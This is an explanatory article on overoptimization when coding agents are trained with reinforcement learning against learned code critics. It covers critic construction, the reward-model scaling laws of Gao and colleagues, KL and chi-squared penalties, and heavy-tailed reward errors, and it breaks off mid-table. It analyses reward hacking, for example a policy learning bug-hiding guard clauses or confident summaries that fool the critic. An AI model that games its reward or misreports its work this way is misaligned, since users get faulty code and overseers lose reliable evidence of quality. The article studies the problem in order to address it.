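# Overoptimization of learned code critics used as reinforcement learning rewards

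## Training a coding agent on a critic's score

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by itself, usually with a terminal and a file editor. Developers can improve it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually comes from running tests on the agent's code, but it can also come from a critic, a second model trained to estimate whether code is correct without running it. Critics make mistakes, and an agent that trains long enough on a critic's score may learn to write code that the critic scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while the code stops improving or gets worse, which researchers call overoptimization. The critic's score is the proxy reward, which training maximizes in place of the true reward, the code's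 actual correctness.

### The training loop

Each training task consists of an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and a snapshot of the repository from the time of the issue. The model being trained, called the policy, searches the files, runs commands, edits code and submits its edits as a diff, called a patch. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including every command and its output. Pan, Wang and colleagues published 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python projects in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). The successful trajectories they collected with commercial models were each about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens long.

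The policy attempts the same issue several times, sampling tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and each attempt gets a reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in attempts with higher rewards slightly more likely and those in attempts with lower rewards slightly less likely. This cycle repeats on further issues for several hundred steps.

"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same issue. A common measure is the group-normalized advantage, which subtracts the group's mean reward from an attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

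A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the policy makes four attempts and only attempt 1 passes the tests. The table compares the advantages under a test-based reward with those under invented critic scores.

| Attempt | Test reward | Advantage | Critic's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.90 | +1.46 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.60 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.30 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.20 | −1.10 |

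The critic ranks the correct attempt first. Attempt 2 is wrong but still has a positive advantage, so training makes attempt 2 more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences between a critic's scores into large updates. If all four attempts fail the tests, every test reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that issue. A critic, however, will almost never give four identical scores. If it scores four wrong patches 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A gap of a few hundredths, quite possibly noise, then produces an update nearly as strong as the one for the only passing attempt in the table. Some teams drop the division, as *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does. Small gaps then produce small updates, but dropping the division doesn't correct an update in the wrong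 direction.

### How trainers build a critic

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an early code critic only to weight the tokens within each program, and took the reward itself from tests. The critic was a small model trained on programming-contest problems to predict, from the problem and a program, whether the result would be a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test or a pass. The reward ranged from −1.0 for a program that did not compile to +1.0 for one that passed every test, minus the reward of a baseline program that the policy wrote without random sampling. Because the token weights were based on the critic's probabilities, they could not be negative. Whether a program became more or less likely therefore depended only on the test results, and a bad critic could at worst assign credit to the wrong tokens.

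The critics now in use for repository work follow a simpler recipe from Pan and colleagues. They ran agents on their tasks, ran the tests on each result, and labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure. Then they fine-tuned a language model to read the trajectory and answer YES or NO. To get a graded score out of a one-word answer, they took the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the two words, l_yes and l_no, and computed

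score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

The exponentials turn log-probabilities back into probabilities, and dividing by the sum for YES and NO excludes the probability the model gave to other words. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.75.

The critic's training set held 2,636 trajectories, half of them successes. Some came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest came from the fine-tuned agent. The critic was used for best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes n attempts at an issue and submits the one the critic scores highest. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues checked by people, the agent solved 20.6% with a single attempt and 32.0% when the critic chose among 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of the issues, so the critic picked a wrong patch on about a quarter of the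 issues where a correct one was available.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a critic the same way in *R2E-Gym*, but theirs also read the final patch as a separate item. Using the critic to choose among 26 attempts raised their agent's score from 34.4% to 42.8% on the same benchmark. Neither team used its critic as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, kept the YES/NO format, enlarged the training set to about 100,000 trajectories and included the score in a coding agent's reward. Xu and colleagues instead used a critic that reads four patches for the same issue side by side, reasons about them in writing and names the correct ones. It judged 72.2% of patches correctly in their evaluation. They then trained an agent with this critic as its only source of reward, giving 1 for a patch the critic accepted and 0 otherwise. In just under 300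 steps, the agent reached 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points above the starting model, and its test results rose along with its reward. A critic that misjudges more than a quarter of patches can therefore still train an agent usefully, at least for a run of that length from a weak starting point.

All the repository critics described here were trained on labels based on test results. If a test checks too little, a wrong patch enters the training data as a YES, and if a test requires one particular wording of an error message, a valid patch enters as a NO. The supplement to *CodeRL*, which used 200 generated programs for each contest problem, reports a significant gap between results on the few example tests in the problem statement and results on the fuller hidden tests, because the example tests let faulty programs through. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy.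 They removed issues that no attempt had solved, which they attribute mostly to unfair tests or vague descriptions, and they expect a large and varied data set to offset much of the remaining noise. This filter removes issues whose tests reject every patch, but it keeps those whose tests accept wrong patches, which teach a critic to approve them.

### Why trainers want one anyway

A critic that imitates the tests adds errors of its own, but it is used partly because running the tests takes much more labor and computing. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 CPU-core hours making 2,438 issues executable, and the packaged environments fill 6 terabytes. Most of the 64,689 issues their scripts extracted never got an environment. Training also needs a separate isolated container for each attempt, so a batch of 64 issues with 8 attempts each needs 512 containers at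 once. Xu and colleagues warn that containers tend to crash under such peaks. Their critic scores a patch in less than a second, while a test run takes minutes.

Coding tasks often have no tests to run. Xu and colleagues examined Python projects with at least 500 GitHub stars and found that only 28.11% of the pull requests that met their quality criteria came with tests. A model can write the missing tests, but Jain and colleagues found that, for most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many did not reproduce the bug or failed on the developers' own fix. On a small share of issues, up to a tenth of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

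Even good tests return very little information. A pass or fail result does not distinguish a nearly finished fix from a hopeless one, and when every attempt in a group gets the same result, the advantages are all zero. Shum and colleagues emphasize this point. A critic's graded score gives the policy a signal to improve on from the first step, including on hard issues where no attempt succeeds yet.

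A critic thus lets trainers use the verdicts from a few thousand well-tested issues to judge patches for a far larger number of untested ones. It is most valuable on those untested issues, where nobody can check its judgments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their critic depends on tests, since it learned from patches labelled using Pan and colleagues' tests. They trained the agent on issues that have tests, rather than on untested ones, but left those tests out of the reward.

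### One bug and two diffs

An invented bug shows what a critic has to tell apart. A shop stores customer accounts under lower-case e-mail addresses, and this function looks up a balance:

```python
def balance(accounts, email):
    account = accounts.get(email)
    return account.total
```

The issue reads: "balance() raises AttributeError for Ana@example.org. She has 40 euros of credit." The lookup fails because of the capital A, `get` returns `None`, and `None` has no `total`. The real fix changes one line:

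```diff
-    account = accounts.get(email)
+    account = accounts.get(email.lower())
```

The other patch is a guard clause:

```diff
     account = accounts.get(email)
+    if account is None:
+        # Unknown customers have no balance.
+        return 0
     return account.total
```

The guard clause turns Ana's 40 euros into 0, although the code is tidy and the comment sounds sensible. It also removes the exception, so the next developer who investigates will have no error message to start from. The guard clause fails a test that expects 40, but both patches pass a test that only calls the function and checks that nothing crashes. Such a test is easy to write for an issue that reports a crash. If enough of the critic's labels came from tests like this, the critic has learned that guard clauses resolve crash reports.

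### Errors that average out and errors that grow

A critic may also score the guard clause too high because of random error. It might give the clause 0.6 in this repository and a similar one 0.3 in another because of variable names or file length. The critic gives the same patch the same wrong score every time, but the error varies across tasks, so the policy can't learn a habit that reliably earns the extra score. Some updates push the policy towards guard clauses and others push it away, and over many issues they mostly cancel, though learning is slower and less steady. Xu and colleagues may have seen some of this. The gradient norm, which measures the size of their agent's updates, settled about 25% above that of earlier agents, and they attributed the difference to the critic's noise. The comparison is across different systems, so other causes are possible. If training repeatedly passes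 over the same issues, the policy can also memorize a lucky error on one of them, but the damage is limited to that issue.

If the critic instead scores guard clauses slightly too high everywhere, its errors don't cancel. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at Ana's bug, one with the real fix and three with the guard clause, and the critic gives the fix 0.70 and each guard clause 0.71. The group-normalized advantages are −1.73 for the fix and +0.58 for each guard clause, the reverse of what a good test would produce. A gap of 0.10 instead of 0.01 would give the same advantages. The same thing happens with other crash reports, even in repositories that share nothing except issues that mention exceptions. Guard clauses become the policy's standard answer, and each time it still produces a real fix, the update makes such fixes less likely. The critic's bias is a systematic error, and the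 policy's learned use of it is exploitation. The policy doesn't need to intend to deceive, because the arithmetic of the update is enough to produce this behavior.

Jain and colleagues found signs that their own critic made a systematic error by relying on what the agent wrote about its work. The critic accepted one incorrect attempt at an issue in the mathematics library SymPy, and the two passages that drew most of its attention were the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. When they trained a critic on patches alone, without trajectories, selection among 26 attempts fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The drop alone is limited evidence of this error, because a trajectory also contains the output of the commands the agent ran, which is good evidence about a patch, and an agent that sounds confident may well be right more often. The agent's confidence can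 be useful evidence as long as the critic hasn't influenced it. But a policy trained on the critic's score can learn to write a confident summary whatever the state of the code, and the summary then stops being evidence that the patch is correct.

During training, the critic also makes errors that nobody could have measured beforehand, because the patches it misjudges did not exist yet. After several hundred updates, the policy might wrap the lookup in a new helper called `safe_balance`, with a long docstring, a logging call and its own test asserting that Ana's balance is 0. If no labelled trajectory looked like that, the critic's score for it is an extrapolation. The score could as easily be too low as too high, but training reinforces new patterns that the critic overrates and eliminates those it underrates, so the policy drifts towards whatever the critic overrates.

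There is decent evidence that critics lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Pan and colleagues trained one critic only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, then used it to choose among their own agent's attempts. The agent's success rate stalled at around 22%, while a critic trained on a mixture that included the agent's own trajectories reached 27% with eight attempts. The mixture was also the larger set, which may account for part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found that several critics that read trajectories did well on one agent's output and noticeably worse on another's. They list the same problem among the limitations of their own work, because their critic's weights stay fixed while the policy improves and its scores may become less accurate.

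### Why training is harder on a critic than selection

Best-of-n selection already puts some optimization pressure on a critic. Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew towards 32. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an odd trajectory to which the critic wrongly gives the top score, and that trajectory is then selected.

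Selection limits the harm, though, because the policy does not change and the critic can only choose among things the policy already does. If one attempt in a thousand contains a trick that fools the critic completely, picking the best of 16 will submit the trick on at most 1.6% of issues. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because updates can make the trick more common. If each update raised the odds of the trick by 5%, it would go from one attempt in a thousand to half of all attempts in about 140 updates. Xu and colleagues ran nearly 300, with 512 scored attempts in each. To slow this kind of drift, trainers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model.

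Most of a critic's errors also don't affect selection, because only the top score counts. In the table above, best-of-four would correctly submit attempt 1 despite the inflated score of 0.60 for attempt 2. Training, however, uses every score. Shum and colleagues explain this by comparing the policy update computed from the critic's scores with the one computed from the true labels. The update weights each trajectory by its reward, so each misjudged trajectory distorts it. They conclude that trainers should look at measures covering a critic's whole range of scores, such as AUC (how often a correct attempt outscores an incorrect one) and calibration (whether scores match actual success rates).

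Further training corrects some of these lesser errors. As long as real fixes score above the wrong patch in attempt 2, they become more common, the group's mean score rises above 0.60, and the wrong patch starts to become less likely. But this depends on the policy finding real fixes. When it cannot yet solve an issue, training will reinforce the highest-scoring wrong patch in the group.

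## How much optimization a learned reward withstands, and what a KL penalty changes

To find the point where training on a learned reward stops helping, researchers must measure the true reward repeatedly during training, which is expensive when people are the judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model. Their experiments concern written answers to general instructions, not code, but later studies of overoptimization still use their design and curves.

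Gao and colleagues defined the true reward as the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each pair from a policy, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, and used the gold model only to grade the results. For a coding agent, a complete and fair test suite would serve as the gold model, and the critic would be the proxy.

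The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture errors in the labels themselves, which for a code critic would be errors in the tests.

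### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the initial policy π_ref:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an answer y, and the sum averages this over all possible answers, weighted by how often the trained policy gives each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy gave an answer 1% of the time before training and always gives it afterward, its KL divergence from the original policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

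When they plotted the gold score against d = √KL, one curve fitted each method:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves away from the initial policy.

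The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n curve than for the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning form after trying several others, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithmic form.

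The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance α − β log d equals β, so the gain at the peak is βd. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gain then declines slowly and returns to zero at d = exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2, which is e times the distance to the peak.

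Because α/β sits in an exponent, a modest change in β moves the peak a long way:

| β (with α = 1) | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 nats | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 nats | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 |

A short run on a fairly good critic may therefore never get near its peak. Xu and colleagues' agent, whose test results were still rising after nearly 300 steps, could be an example.

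Random error can't produce such a peak by itself. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, for example, true reward rises by three quarters of a point for each point of proxy score. It rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Since the gold score did fall in their experiments, they attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the proxy's training distribution. For instance, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A critic that always overrates guard clauses causes the same kind of decline.

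### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. The early gains were therefore about equal across sizes, and the main difference with larger proxies was that the decline started later.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One proxy had a validation loss of 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

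Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the gain in true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The lowest value of this expression, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K), which explains why the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The data set a second limit of the same form. With M comparisons, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, the bound becomes

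gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Increasing the KL divergence K beyond about log(pM) yields no further gain, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, about doubles log M and should raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

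They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward, but plain log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form remains uncertain. They reweighted or selected fixed samples and didn't train any policy. If labelled trajectories had the same effect as comparisons, which is untested, going from Pan and colleagues' 2,636 trajectories to Shum and colleagues' 100,000 would allow about one and a half times the divergence.

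Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits the proxy's errors sooner. In their experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence about current coding agents, because the experiments compared only two sizes, both policies were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy.

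### The divergence of best-of-n selection

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all the answers the policy could give by proxy score, with u as an answer's position from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). For a random answer, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n, u has probability density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n answers can be the winner and the other n − 1 must rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives the formula.

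The calculated divergence is about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.8 nats for n = 16. These values are upper limits because the derivation assumes that every attempt is different. A policy that always writes the same patch has the same output with or without selection, so its divergence is zero for any n.

By the formula, selection would need more than a billion attempts to reach 20 nats. A reinforcement learning run at 20 nats has not necessarily optimized that hard, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement. Each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, and some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement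 learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The KL divergence of a whole attempt is the sum over all the tokens the policy writes, so it grows with the attempt's length. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens reaches 20 nats with an average divergence of 0.004 nats per token. A KL divergence measured as safe on single answers therefore can't be used as the limit for an agent.

### What a KL penalty selects

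A KL penalty makes the distance part of the objective. The policy maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ · KL

where r(y) is the critic's score for output y and the weight λ is the price of one nat in units of score. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

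λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term, a divergence that is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and then rescaled.

Consider a wrong patch that the reference policy writes with probability 0.001 and the critic scores at 1.0. A correct patch has probability 0.1 and scores 0.9. After training to the optimum, the ratio of wrong to correct is

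(0.001 / 0.1) · exp((1.0 − 0.9)/λ) = 0.01 · exp(0.1/λ)

At λ = 0.01 the wrong patch is about 220 times as likely as the correct one. At λ = 0.1 the correct patch is about 37 times as likely as the wrong one. The two are equally likely when exp(0.1/λ) = 100, which gives λ = 0.1/log 100 ≈ 0.022.

A trainer can't simply choose a large λ, because the penalty also holds back rare correct patches. Suppose that on another issue the correct patch has reference probability 0.001 and scores 0.9, while a common wrong patch has probability 0.1 and scores 0.5. Training makes the correct patch more likely than the wrong one only if λ is below 0.4/log 100 ≈ 0.087. The correct patch is therefore more likely on both issues when λ is between 0.022 and 0.087. With a slightly worse critic, there might be no λ that works for both.

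The KL penalty doesn't correct errors that are already common in the reference policy. In the example of Ana's account, the reference policy gives the guard clause a higher probability than the real fix, and the critic gives it a higher score, so the guard clause remains more likely at every λ. A large λ keeps the ratio of the two near its original value, while a small λ shifts it further toward the guard clause.

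Group normalization can weaken the penalty further. If a trainer divides the scores by the group's standard deviation but applies the penalty separately, the penalty's effective weight relative to the raw scores is roughly λ times that standard deviation. In a group whose scores differ by only a few hundredths, a weight of 0.1 is then equivalent to a weight of at most a few thousandths.

In practice, a penalty may offer little that stopping earlier would not. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping there. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They switched the penalty off in all their other experiments. They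 caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and their algorithm already limited the size of each update. If the result holds, λ is another way to set the stopping point, and trainers still need some measurement of the true reward to choose it.

### Errors that defeat the penalty

Some reward errors are so extreme that a KL penalty can't contain them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing an extremely overrated output.

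For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference policy. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises the average score by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats from the reference policy. Raising the frequency of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies exist whose proxy reward grows without limit in this way, while their divergence shrinks to zero and their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

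They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high. They concede that the errors probably aren't independent of the true reward in practice.

The scores of two open reward models for text looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that the larger model scored about 1.9 points above average. But the sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

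The theorem does not apply to most code critics, because their scores are computed from the probabilities of YES and NO and lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. A trainer who used the raw difference between the two log-probabilities would lose that protection, since the difference is unbounded. A bounded score can still be overoptimized in the ordinary way, as with the wrong patch that scored 1.0.

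Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different measure of distance. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behaviour, and they speak of reward hacking when optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

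true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the trained policy's behaviour. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees any improvement. Using the bound requires an estimate of r, which for a code critic requires correctness labels on the reference policy's attempts.

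KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² uses the ratio itself, so χ² is much more sensitive to patches that were rare before training. The table gives the penalty for raising each patch from the λ example to half of all outputs, with the probabilities of the other outputs reduced in proportion. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses the square root of χ².

| Patch raised to probability 0.5 | KL | χ² | √χ² |
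|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch, from 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Wrong patch, from 0.001 | 2.76 | 249 | 15.8 |

KL penalizes the wrong patch about 5 times as much as the correct one, and √χ² penalizes it about 12 times as much. A correct patch that used to be rare would be penalized just as heavily as the wrong one.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a text model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 before training. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The 0.13 advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27. The large drop without a penalty doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since stopping that run earlier might also have avoided it. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best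 weight for each penalty using the true reward, which isn't available when training on issues without tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues' other proposal, which may matter more for agents, is to penalize divergence between the trained and reference policies in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. The usual penalty compares the policies' choices at each step, but a small change in one choice can lead to very different situations later. They estimate the new penalty with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In a simulator of insulin treatment, no penalty on choices improved on the reference policy, while penalties on situations reduced that policy's losses by up to a third. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that gives a single answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools over many turns, as coding agents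 do, but none of their experiments involved code.

### KL penalties in code training

Searches found no experiment that trained a model on a learned code critic's score both with and without a KL penalty. The nearest case is an experiment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own confidence in its output. Without a penalty, the model's answers shrank to about 607 tokens and its accuracy was down to 9.3% at step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% at step 80, with answers of about 1,460 tokens. The penalty slowed the growth of the model's confidence but didn't stop accuracy from declining. Because the two accuracies come from different steps, they don't show how much of the difference is due to the penalty. The model's confidence is also a different reward from the score of a critic trained on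 test results.

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes a system that trains a model to write review comments on code changes and subtracts a KL penalty from the learned reward. The stated reason for the penalty is that the model might otherwise produce meaningless text with a high score. This protects the readability of comments, which is easier than protecting the correctness of patches. A KL penalty would do little to discourage the guard clause, which is readable and which the reference policy often writes. Other trainers drop the KL term, as NVIDIA did for its Nemotron-Cascade models, so there is no settled practice.

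### Using the critic to choose training data

Trainers can also limit optimization by using the critic only to choose which recorded attempts the policy should imitate. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, released a critic in March 2026 that researchers have tested in this role. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how it was trained on about 150,000 segments of real users' sessions, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished.

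Few of these segments had a usable outcome. For about 6%, the researchers knew whether the project had merged the resulting pull request. For about 4%, they could compute code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the merged version. To use the rest as well, they had a language model label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood instructions or a frustrated reply from the user. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict these features together with the outcome.

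In OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a critic trained only on benchmark attempts had an AUC of 0.45 for code survival, slightly worse than guessing, while the best critic trained on real sessions reached 0.69. The paper gives this gap as the reason for training on production data.

Wang and colleagues then tested selection on 148 SWE-bench Verified issues where some of eight recorded attempts had succeeded and others had failed. A random choice was correct 57.9% of the time, the best critic's choice 73.8%, and the benchmark-trained critic's choice only 45.6%. Best-of-8 selection amounts to a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats, so even very weak optimization against the benchmark-trained critic did harm. Selecting between just two attempts was already worse than choosing at random, so there was no initial range in which more optimization improved accuracy. The benchmark-trained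 critic's AUC over all benchmark attempts was 0.59, but this measure pools attempts from different issues. A critic can therefore score above 0.5 by recognizing easy issues, even if it ranks the attempts at any one issue badly.

In the training experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter coding model separately on three sets of 3,673 segments: those with the highest critic scores, segments whose code had survived completely, and a random set. They tested each resulting model on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified.

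| Training data | Issues solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Code survived completely | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on the critic's selection solved six more issues than the starting model and eight more than the model trained on the random set. With 500 issues, differences this small could be chance. Selecting by actual survival worked better than selecting by the critic's prediction, so the critic is at best a partial substitute when the outcome is unknown.

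Filtering fine-tuning data with the critic applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. Keeping the top 3,673 of roughly 150,000 segments makes each chosen segment about 41 times as common in the data, a KL divergence of 3.7 nats from the full set. As in best-of-n selection, the critic can only select from existing segments, which limits overoptimization. This protection would weaken with every round if the fine-tuned agent generated the next set of segments and the process were repeated.

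The critic has been tested for selecting among attempts, stopping as soon as an attempt scores high enough, and choosing training data in this way. OpenHands offers the first two in its developer tools. Wang and colleagues also propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but their main experiments do not test this. They warn that relying on critic scores as the only measure of quality could lead to reward hacking.

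## Two critics that select patches equally well but train agents differently

Researchers usually judge a critic by how many issues an agent solves with best-of-n selection. Shum and colleagues compared two critics, called verifiers A and B, that were nearly equal by this measure. Selection with A raised an agent's solve rate by 4.7 percentage points and selection with B by 4.5, a difference of one issue in 500. They then used each critic as a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent trained on A improved smoothly, but the agent trained on B became unstable and its solve rate eventually collapsed.

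Both critics were early versions of SWE-RM, each trained on 20,000 trajectories. The mix of trajectories and the quality of the scores differed between them.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes to failures in the training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Models that produced the trajectories | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Source of the issues | Several data sets | SWE-rebench only |
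| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |

SWE-rebench is a set of GitHub issues collected with an automated pipeline. In the training setup Shum and colleagues describe, the policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on recorded agent sessions. It made 16 attempts at each issue, and training used group-normalized advantages and no KL penalty.

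Shum and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the last two rows of the table.

### Measuring all of a critic's scores

AUC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt, in which the correct attempt scores higher. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The following table shows invented scores from two critics for five attempts at one issue.

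| Attempt | Correct? | Critic 1's score | Advantage | Critic 2's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.46 | 0.9 | +1.63 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.7 | +0.80 | 0.2 | −1.22 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | −0.86 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 5 | No | 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.3 | −0.82 |

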